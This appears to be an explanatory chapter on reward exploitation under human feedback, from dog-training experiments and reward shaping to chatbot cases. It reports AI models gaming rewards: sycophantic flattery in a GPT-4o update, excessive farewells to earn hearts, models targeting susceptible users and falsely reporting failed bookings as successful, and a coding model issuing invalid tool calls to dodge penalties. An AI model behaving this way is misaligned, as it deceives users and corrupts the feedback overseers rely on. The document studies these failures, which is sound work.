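Two laps earn 2, which is more than the reward of 1 for reaching the house. A dog that walks straight to the house also collects 1.5 on the way, for a total of 2.5. Walking one lap first raises the total to 3.5, and each further lap adds another point, so if nothing ends the game, the best policy is never to go in.

A shorter loop earns reward even faster. From the tile beside the house, the dog can step down into the garden, left onto the path, then up and right, earning +1 in four steps.

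This arithmetic assumes that a later reward is worth as much as an immediate one. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a dog beside the house gets 1 for going in and 2.09 for walking the short loop forever. With γ = 0.8, the loop is worth only 0.81, and the dog goes in. A learner with a low enough γ avoids these loops, but it also can't plan for benefits several steps away.

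Some participants scored the steps differently from this example. Ho and colleagues found two large groups of 17 participants each. One group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The other rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could earn praise by walking back and forth. Only one participant gave scores that suited a learner trying to maximise its reward.

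The slider mixed treats and shocks with praise and scolding, and participants might have thought of these as different kinds of response. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Half had a slider with only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and half had one with only spoken responses. The scores contained at least one profitable loop for 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

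### Training one dog over several days

Real trainers work with the same learner for a while and may reduce their rewards as it improves. In the second experiment of 2015, 37 people trained one dog over eight "game days". The dog followed a script, although participants believed it was responding to them. It improved over the first five days, performed perfectly on the next two, and walked the six-step loop on the last day.

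The total reward for the loop now averaged +0.67, and it was positive for 24 of the 37 participants. Rewards for correct steps had fallen since the early days but were still well above zero.

The 2019 paper tested whether rewards would disappear with more practice. Another 41 people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The average total reward for the loop was +0.19, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Long training therefore removed most of the gain from this loop, but participants still gave about 0.4 for a correct step along the path, so other loops could still have had a positive total.

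### Learners that respond to the scores

For the last set of experiments, Ho and colleagues replaced the scripted dogs, which couldn't exploit the rewards people gave, with working learning algorithms. In each of three studies, the researchers assigned 180 people to six algorithms, 30 to each, and each person trained a learner for ten game days. A day ended when the learner reached the goal or had taken ten steps.

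Four of the algorithms treated the scores as rewards to maximise. Two of these learned by trial and error, and two planned ahead using a map of the grid. Within each pair, one predicted zero reward for untried steps and the other predicted a large reward. The remaining two algorithms treated a score as evidence about which step the trainer wanted.

In the first study, participants taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but they taught the whole task only to the two kinds that treated scores as evidence. As groups, the four kinds that maximised reward collected rewards on the path without going into the house. Some individual learners in these groups did go in, more often those that learned by trial and error.

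The better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the harder it was to train. Learners that planned ahead did worse than learners without a model of their environment, and those that explored optimistically did worse than those that settled for the first rewards they found. The less capable learners sometimes went into the house because they had not discovered that circling earned more reward.

In simulations, all six algorithms learned the task from a fixed scheme that punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path and reserved a large reward for reaching the house. People could have used this scheme, but they didn't move towards it even as they watched the learner go in circles. They didn't cut their rewards for correct steps along the path any more for reward-maximising learners than for others, and in the first study they gave slightly more to learners that planned ahead.

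The second study removed the random steps that learners took 20% of the time in the first study, since these might have confused trainers. The third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without tracking dirt onto a white carpet. In both studies, people again had much more success with learners that treated scores as evidence.

These experiments meet the definition of exploitation more directly than anything in the chatbot studies. The scores came from people, went to the learner without a reward model in between, and rose while the learner failed at a task with an obvious correct outcome. However, the setting was very artificial and the training was short, at ten days of ten steps each. Trainers who watched hundreds of steps might have changed their approach.

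### When added rewards are safe

Programmers had run into the same problem with rewards they wrote themselves. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated cyclist that received extra reward for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop to collect the extra reward repeatedly. Adding rewards to guide a learner is called shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential and written Φ, and the added reward for moving from one state to another must be the change in potential:

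added reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Without discounting (γ = 1), the added rewards around any loop sum to zero because the learner returns to the potential it started from. Any other form of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some tasks.

Suppose the four path tiles on the garden grid have potentials of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and every garden tile has a potential of −0.25. Each step forward along the path then gives a reward of 0.25. Stepping into the garden from the tile beside the house gives −1, moving within the garden gives 0, and stepping from the garden onto the starting tile gives 0.25. The rewards around the loop add up to 0.75 − 1 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.

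Under this scheme, the penalty for a step into the garden has to cancel all the reward the trainer has already given for progress. The penalty is 1 beside the house but only 0.25 at the start. A person who sees one step by an unfamiliar dog has little reason to score it this way, since the mistake looks the same in both places.

### Praise as a signal

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to tell the learner "that was correct" and expect it to draw the right conclusion. On this view, part of the fault lies with the algorithm, which maximizes rewards that people intend as messages.

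The same scores can work when an algorithm treats them as evidence, as two of the algorithms did. One of them initially assigns equal probability to 2,592 possible target behaviours. If the trainer gives a step a score of f, the algorithm multiplies the odds that the step is correct by e^(2f). Praise of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 2.7, a treat worth 1 multiplies them by 7.4, and a scolding of −0.5 divides them by 2.7. If the trainer does nothing, the odds don't change.

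If this learner walks the loop, the praise for leaving the garden makes it more confident that it should leave when it is there, and the scolding makes it more confident that it should not go in. More laps would strengthen both conclusions, but neither gives it a reason to walk another lap.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) makes the related argument that praise and blame work best as information about an action's value. An action's reward is what it brings immediately, while its value includes everything it leads to later. Stepping onto the path is good only because the path leads to the house, so a learner that adds up the praise for every step counts the benefit of reaching the house several times.

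The signalling account predicts that trainers will punish the dog for walking away from the house, yet many participants rewarded any step on the path. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers were teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go, or that they expected it to recognise path tiles as a type. The account also doesn't explain why rewards faded as the dog improved.

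The scores in the first experiment may have been coherent in the sense used earlier. A trainer who always gives 0.5 for a correct step and −0.5 for an incorrect one applies a single fixed scale of correctness. Going in circles earns reward because the learner adds up these scores, which it should not do with a measure of correctness.

### Scores that depend on past performance

A second problem does make scores incoherent. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) told online workers that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing green tiles. A bad dog walked straight through the tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant watched one kind of dog for two rounds, and in the third round every dog took the detour.

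The researchers compared the scores, on a scale from −50 to 50, for the first step of that round, which was the same for all the dogs.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean score for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The evidence that the average after bad behaviour is positive is weak, but that average clearly differs from the other two. A reward model given only the step and the score would have to treat this variation in scores as noise, although it depends systematically on what the dog had done before.

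MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's scores resemble what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

advantage = value of taking this action now − value of carrying on as usual

If three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, the second has an advantage of +1 when the learner always takes the first, and −1 when it always takes the third. Once the learner has settled on the best action, that action has an advantage of 0, which would explain why trainers reward a well-trained dog less.

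The match is only approximate. The alright dog was behaving as usual, so its step should have scored about 0, but it got the lowest average of the three. The trainers in the 2019 paper were still rewarding correct steps after a week of perfect performance, when those steps should also have scored about 0. If scores were exact advantages measured against one fixed policy, they would satisfy Ng and colleagues' condition, with the value of each state as its potential. Circling would then earn a net reward only if the task itself rewarded it, and the garden task doesn't.

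If a trainer stops praising a behaviour because the learner has mastered it, a learner that treats praise as a measure of the behaviour's value may unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm, COACH, that treats each score as an estimate of advantage and adjusts the policy directly. They used it to train a small robot to perform five behaviours. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH settles on a stable policy if people's scores equal the advantage, but doesn't show that they do.

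### Comparisons leave the value of a step open

Ho and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare two steps, so their experiments can't show whether comparisons would have prevented the circling. There is a mathematical reason to doubt that comparisons alone would prevent it.

In tasks with many steps, annotators usually watch two short clips of behaviour, called segments, and choose the better one. The standard method assumes that they prefer the segment whose rewards have the larger sum, apart from noise, and fits the Bradley-Terry model to those sums. As with single responses, a constant c added to every reward cancels out, provided that both segments have the same number of steps, k:

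(sum A + k × c) − (sum B + k × c) = sum A − sum B

Comparisons therefore can't determine c, but c can decide whether the learner ever finishes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a task that costs 1 per step until the learner reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step turns the cost into a gain of 1. On the garden grid, with no separate reward for the house, the totals would be:

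| Route | Steps | Total at −1 per step | Total at +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight into the house | 4 | −4 | +4 |
| One lap, then into the house | 10 | −10 | +10 |
| 100 steps without going in | 100 | −100 | +100 |

With the first set of rewards, the best policy is to go straight in, and with the second it is to stay out as long as possible. Both sets fit every comparison of equal-length segments equally well, even if the annotators never make a mistake. The dog trainers' ratings did determine the value of a step, but at a level that rewarded circling. These comparisons don't determine that level, so it depends on chance or on the developer's choice.

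Developers can avoid the problem by making every attempt last the same number of steps, because the constant c then adds the same amount to every policy's total. They can also treat a finished attempt as continuing with steps worth zero. A clip in which the learner finishes early then contains fewer steps that earn c, so developers can infer c from comparisons with other clips. Knox and colleagues found that without such a correction, the standard method performed catastrophically in tasks of varying length.

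### Preferences that reflect regret

Knox and colleagues also question whether people compare clips by adding up the rewards in each. For example, two clips might show a learner that gets a reward of −1 for each step and starts four steps from its goal. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip total −2, yet most people would prefer the first.

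Knox and colleagues suggest that people respond to regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When the outcome of each action is certain,

regret = best total possible from the start − (rewards in the segment + best total possible from its end)

The best total from the starting point is −4. Two steps towards the goal earn −2 and leave a best remaining total of −2, so the regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. Two steps away also earn −2 but leave a best remaining total of −6, so the regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4.

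To test this idea, they taught online workers a delivery game with known payoffs. Each step cost money, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 workers. Regret predicted the choices better than summed rewards did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Random guessing would give 0.69. The regret model typically gave the choices people made a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model, so even the better model left much of their behaviour unexplained.

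Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later asked, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), what happens if people judge by regret but the developer assumes that they add up rewards. The fitted model then gives each action's advantage relative to the best possible behaviour, which the developer uses as the action's reward.

If the numbers were exact, the mistake would be harmless, because the best action in every state would get 0 and every worse action would get a negative number. In a task the learner ought to finish, any loop includes at least one wrong step, so circling would lose reward.

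However, a fitted model has errors, and the undetermined constant can push its numbers above zero. If any loop then has a positive total, a learner that maximises the sum will never finish. Knox and colleagues simulated 1,080 training runs on small grids, with preferences generated from regret. They compared a learner that maximised the sum of the fitted numbers with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better learner was the one the researchers had predicted from whether the loop with the highest total gained or lost reward.

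Adding the same constant to every action's score doesn't change which action scores highest, so the constant doesn't affect a learner that takes the highest-scoring action in each state. Ho and colleagues recommend a similar approach for ratings. With both ratings and comparisons, people judge which action is better at a given point, and the harm comes from treating those judgements as rewards to be added up over time. Comparisons therefore don't prevent positive reward cycles by themselves.

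### How far this applies to chatbots

A chatbot that gives a single answer to a prompt can't repeat a cycle of actions to collect more reward, because the task ends after one response and one reward. The chatbot produces its answer piece by piece, but in the usual set-up the reward model scores only the finished answer, so the chatbot can't collect a reward halfway through and then go back to collect it again.

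Ho and colleagues also point out that a learner making only one choice behaves the same way whether it treats praise as a signal or as an incentive. Their results are therefore not evidence that single-item ratings of single answers can be exploited.

Even in conversations with several turns, developers of systems such as ChatGPT have generally trained each response as a separate one-step task, according to Knox and colleagues, who call this choice unexplained. Ignoring later turns does prevent loops. If a developer instead added up approvals across the conversation, such as a thumbs-up after each turn, a chatbot would earn 1 for solving a problem in one turn but could earn 5 for spreading the same solution over five turns.

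An AI agent that works through many steps could earn reward by repeatedly returning to the same state. Suppose that an annotator scores a coding agent's changes one at a time, giving 0.5 for fixing a bug and −0.25 for introducing one. An agent trained on the sum could gain 0.25 each time it introduced a bug and fixed it. This hypothetical example has the same structure as the garden path. As in that case, the remedy would be to score the finished program or to make the penalty for introducing a bug cancel the reward for fixing it.

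Past performance could affect even the ratings of single answers. Annotators used to a better chatbot may give a lower score to an answer that would have impressed them a year earlier. In pooled ratings, this would have the same effect as replacing lenient annotators with strict ones, and pairwise comparison offers the same protection against it. MacGlashan and colleagues studied only virtual dogs, so the size of this effect in chatbot ratings is unknown.

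## Thumbs-up buttons as a training signal

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside many chatbots' answers collect single-item ratings from users at almost no cost. A chatbot trained on these ratings may gain approval without giving better answers, even if it gives only one answer to a prompt and so can't collect praise by repeating a cycle of actions. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that it had trained partly on such clicks, and Meta reported that a chatbot trained to collect heart reactions had started saying goodbye too often.

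### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

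OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

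A small change in the weight given to thumbs data can change which answer gets the higher combined reward. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 unit above a flattering one, while the thumbs data put the flattering answer 3 units ahead. With 20% of the weight on thumbs data, the candid answer leads by 0.2 units, but with 30%, the flattering answer leads by the same amount.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out a few days earlier and blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". It described thumbs data as an established part of how OpenAI shapes its models, so the April update seems to have given the data a new role rather than introduced them. Neither account states the weight of the new reward or reports what happened without it, so the part that thumbs data played is OpenAI's judgement rather than a measured effect.

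OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare the results, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

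These A/B tests normally track thumbs ratings, how much people use the chatbot, and which answer they prefer in side-by-side comparisons. OpenAI did not publish separate results for each. According to four employees cited in a New York Times report, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, users preferred the winning candidate's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. If "preferred" includes side-by-side choices, comparisons by ordinary users also failed to reveal the problem.

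Another reprint of the report, The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), dates one of the first warning signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. The reward added in April can't explain those earlier conversations, although previous uses of thumbs data might have contributed to them.

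After the episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before releases, and treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It did not say it would stop training on thumbs data, and it still considered a thumbs-down a useful sign that something had gone wrong.

### What an approval leaves out

A thumbs-up records how one answer seemed to one user at the time. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a plan to open a café, and the chatbot praises the plan without mentioning that it needs a licence. If the user doesn't know about the licence, they have no reason to disapprove. Seeing a second answer that mentioned it would expose the omission, and if that answer were calmer, the first answer's praise might look excessive. As with the dictionaries, people have trouble judging some qualities without something to compare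 them with.

Asking users to compare two answers would not necessarily fix this, because they might still choose the answer that praises them, and comparison data can also reward sycophancy. It would not help with timing either, because users would usually choose between the answers before acting on one, just as they usually click the thumbs-up button before acting on an answer.

Self-selection is a separate problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as clicks, copies and skips. They point out that the absence of a reaction is not a clear negative, and that some responses are more likely than others to draw a reaction at all. The following invented figures show how this can reverse a ranking when 1,000 people see each answer:

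| | Flattering answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 600 | 700 |
| Share of satisfied users who click | 2% | 0.5% |
| Share of dissatisfied users who click | 1% | 1% |
| Expected thumbs-up | 12 | 3.5 |
| Expected thumbs-down | 4 | 3 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of clicks | 75% | 54% |

The plain answer satisfies more people, but the flattering answer gets a higher approval rate because the users it satisfies are more likely to click thumbs-up. Collecting more clicks would make the measured rates more precise, but the ranking would still be wrong. Optional pairwise comparisons can have the same problem if the users who choose to respond differ from those who don't.

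In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. Flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, which fits these concerns.

The share of thumbs-up ratings was also above average when the transcript suggested that a user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, such as by sending a message it had drafted. These users often expressed regret. People apparently penalised harm they had noticed. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response. People who ask a chatbot to confirm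 a belief may give high ratings whatever it says.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on users' approvals and then tested it on users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About one message in 1,000 receives one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, to predict whether a message would get a heart. They counted messages without hearts as negatives, though most of the users who saw them had probably expressed no opinion.

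One reason for choosing hearts was that new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active in their second week. This correlation does not show that the hearted responses made people stay, because enthusiastic users may both give more hearts and stay longer.

The reward model scored a message that had received a heart above one that had not about 85% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because the two messages came from different conversations. A model could do well by recognising friendly conversations, which would not help a policy choose between answers to the same prompt. A second test, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, is more convincing. The average scores of ten chatbot versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had measured in how often users gave hearts.

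Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. Reward models trained on annotators' comparisons rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from users.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
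| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The gains in hearts were 9.7% (95% interval 0.7% to 19%) and 28% (19% to 37%). These intervals treat every prompt as independent. One user can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Farewells increased because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Users often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, but saying goodbye earlier doesn't make a conversation pleasant. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight sometimes replied to gibberish by saying goodbye repeatedly. This is exploitation because the farewells raised the predicted reward without serving the user.

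Farewells explain little of the 28% gain, however. If they remained twice as likely to attract hearts, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would raise the overall heart rate by about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, since answer length barely changed. The largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Warmth may be part of a good answer in such conversations, so the gain may not all be exploitation. For factual questions, warmth is closer to a distractor feature, and Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

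The helpfulness score could have fallen 16% even if users' hearts did not directly conflict with annotators' comparisons, because putting more weight on hearts left less of the training effort for helpfulness. The researchers found that the two rewards were generally positively correlated.

### Training on approvals without pairs

The Bradley-Terry loss and DPO both need two responses to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up applies to only one. Meta addressed this by training a classifier on single messages. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the policy directly on responses marked desirable or undesirable. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

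KTO starts from the same implied reward as DPO:

r = log(probability under the policy / probability under the original model)

With equal weights on approvals and rejections, the losses are

approved response: loss = 1 − σ(β × (r − z))

rejected response: loss = 1 − σ(β × (z − r))

where β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and z is the reference point, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the original model. With β at 0.1, an approved response has a loss of 0.50 when r equals z, 0.27 when r is 10 units higher, and 0.73 when it is 10 units lower. For a rejected response, the last two figures swap places.

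The reference point, z, partly replaces the missing second response. If the policy raises r for all responses, z rises too and the loss does not fall. The loss falls only if the policy favours the features that distinguish approved responses from the rest. KTO estimates z by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same small batch and averaging the rewards, using zero if the average is negative.

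The loss also flattens at both ends. When r is 50 units from z, a response influences training only about 3% as much as when r equals z. Approved responses that the policy has made very unlikely therefore have little effect on training under KTO. This is useful if a user clicked by mistake, but harmful if the response was unusual and good. Developers can give more weight to a label that is much rarer than the other. For one approval per ten rejections, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting each approval 10 to 15 times as heavily as each rejection.

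Researchers compared KTO with DPO by training Mistral-7B on a public set of human preferences. GPT-4 then judged each model's answers against reference answers from the dataset, preferring the DPO model's answers 60.0% of the time and the KTO model's 65.2%. When the researchers kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data, KTO still won 63.1% of the time. The margins of error were nearly four points, so KTO with single responses was at least close to DPO but not clearly better. *MR-Align* (2025) later adapted KTO to improve factual accuracy, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapted it to train diffusion language models.

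Han and colleagues ran a similar test on reward models. They took Anthropic's comparisons of helpful answers, kept one randomly chosen response from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data.

Both tests show that an algorithm can learn from approvals without being given the competing response. But the approvals came from comparisons, so the people who gave them had seen both responses. The tests do not show that users who see only one response give equally good labels.

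### Simulated users who approve of bad advice

*KTO* trained on a fixed set of judgements. A company that retrains on its users' clicks creates a loop, because each new policy influences the next set of clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied such a loop with other language models playing the users. They collected conversations with a safety-trained Llama 3 model, applied KTO to those with especially high or low approval, and repeated the process with the updated model.

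In one setting, simulated users wanted support for a harmful habit and approved when they got it. In others, they asked about politics, considered a risky action for the first time, or tried to make a booking with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure, and they tended to disapprove when the model reported it. Within a few rounds, the model began to encourage harmful habits and falsely report that bookings had succeeded.

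Williams and colleagues then made only some users in the first setting susceptible, meaning that they approved of harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour among them while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It identified them from clues in the background information the researchers supplied about each user. The effect also occurred when these clues did not describe users as gullible.

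An example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose that the 2% of users who are susceptible give +1 for harmful encouragement and −1 for sound advice, while everyone else does the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns −0.96. A policy that distinguishes the two groups and gives each the response it prefers earns 1.00. The extra reward is only 0.04, but the ratings of the other 98% don't offset it, because those users still get sound advice.

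This targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped most of the lying, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking.

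The experiment shows what training can do when approvals are exploitable, but it doesn't measure how many people give such approvals. No real users took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users approve of harmful answers. They argue that a small minority of real users might plausibly respond this way.

Williams and colleagues consider user feedback easier to exploit than annotator feedback because a conversation gives the policy information about the user who will judge it. A policy usually has no information about the individual annotator, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general. This difference depends on who gives the feedback, not on whether they rate one answer or compare two. A susceptible user who saw two answers might still choose the harmful one, and a user who can't see that a booking failed might still prefer the answer that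 reports success.

### Separating the format from the judges

None of these cases tested approvals against comparisons by the same people. OpenAI changed several parts of its training at once. At Meta, users gave the approvals and annotators gave the comparisons, so the two signals differed in who judged, what instructions they had and how free they were not to answer, as well as in format. Williams and colleagues used only approvals.

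Sharma and colleagues come somewhat closer to a contrast. They found that users gave flagged conversations more approval than average, then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out harmful deference, and selected those with the highest reward. This selection did not change the share of problematic responses much.

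The reward model therefore did not show the strong preference that users' clicks seemed to imply. But this could be because it was trained for honesty and harmlessness, which users needn't consider when they click. The artificial prompts also differed from the rated conversations, and the language model's grades of the responses were noisy.

A direct test would randomly assign users of one chatbot either to approve single answers or to choose between two, and train a policy on each set of judgements. Independent graders would then check both policies' answers for flattery and omissions. Requiring a judgement from a random sample of users in each group would show how much self-selection matters, and giving the same tasks to paid annotators would show how much the results depend on who the judges are.

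Without such a test, the Meta experiment supports the narrower conclusion that training on users' approvals can produce exploitation in a deployed chatbot, even with other rewards in place. It does not show that comparisons by the same users would have prevented the exploitation.

### Kept edits and unhappy replies

Some developers now infer approval from what users do after a response. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates the method's announcement to March 2026, these reactions include whether a user keeps a suggested edit and whether they send a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the share of edits that stayed in users'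 code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

A user who keeps a code edit is still judging one response without comparing it with another. Unlike a thumbs-up, this signal does not depend on the user choosing to press a rating button, and the user may have run the code before deciding. It will still miss faults that take months to appear.

Composer also learned to exploit these rewards. To read files or run commands, the model has to issue a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so a failed task with an invalid call carried no penalty. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This is a form of selection bias in which the policy influences which of its responses are judged. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

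Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to go unnoticed by real users, who are trying to get something done, than in a simulation. That is plausible for code, where a missing edit is obvious, but less so for flattery, which seems to have helped the GPT-4o update in its A/B tests.

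An approval rate can also rise because users see fewer responses. ZenML's *LLMOps database* describes how Cursor trained its code-completion model, Tab, to offer a suggestion only when the user was likely enough to accept it. The model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28%. If Tab had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The benefit was mostly fewer interruptions, which the acceptance rate does not measure.

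Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work for hours between messages from the user. Feedback will then be rarer, but it will apply to a complete result instead of a single edit. The user will be able to check whether the whole program works, but will probably have no second program to compare it with.

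## Side-by-side judging and the pull of confident or lengthy style

Much of the evidence so far favours showing annotators two answers, because the second can reveal what the first leaves out. But the answers also differ in tone, length and layout, and a judge who sees them together may choose based on those differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues restyled answers to be more appealing but no better. Judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared answers, but in only 9% when they scored them one at a time. This is the strongest evidence that comparisons are easier to exploit than single-item ratings, though all the judges were language models.

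### How the researchers restyled the answers

Tripathi and colleagues used three distractor features that were irrelevant to the criterion the judges had to apply. These were an assertive tone, prolixity (long words and complicated sentences), and sycophancy (heavy politeness and praise). In one example, a chatbot answered 15 to a puzzle about bus passengers, but the correct answer is 38. The assertive version of this answer called it "indisputable" that 15 people had boarded.

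For the first dataset, the researchers adapted 400 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Each prompt combined a question with three formatting rules, such as using bullet points, and the judges had to consider only the rules. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three and then restyled it, so both versions should have been equally good.

The second dataset, MT-Bench, has 80 open-ended questions with answers from six older chatbots. No program can check the quality of these answers, so the researchers checked whether each judge's preference changed. A judge first compared or scored two original answers. OpenAI's o3-mini model then restyled the losing answer, and the judge evaluated the pair again. If the restyled answer won, the researchers counted a flip.

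Four open models served as judges. To score, they saw one answer and rated it from 1 to 7. To compare, they saw two answers and chose one or declared a tie, and the researchers combined the results from both answer orders to limit position bias. In the table, the flips come from MT-Bench and the ties from the formatting dataset.

| Judge | Flips, scoring | Flips, comparing | Ties, scoring | Ties, comparing |
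|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The gap between scoring and comparing is large for every judge, and the bigger models were no more resistant than the small ones. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the distractor features themselves. Averaged over judges, the flip rate for comparisons was 35.5% with assertiveness, 35.2% with prolixity and 34.9% with sycophancy. Three such different styles are unlikely to be almost equally appealing. Since o3-mini rewrote answers from older and mostly weaker models, it may have improved the wording in all three cases. A control group of answers that o3-mini rewrote in a neutral style would separate the effect of the distractors from the effect of better wording.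 Either way, the same rewriting affected comparisons much more than scores.

The answers in the formatting dataset were not always equal either. One published example forbids the words "yes" and "no", but the assertive version of the answer uses "no" twice. A judge who gave both versions the same score would have missed this violation, so some of the tied scores may be mistakes.

### Why a small difference can decide a comparison

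Tripathi and colleagues argue that comparison amplifies small differences. If two answers follow the instructions equally well, they may differ only in style, and a judge looking for a winner will choose on style. The judges were told to declare a tie when the answers were equally good, but they rarely did.

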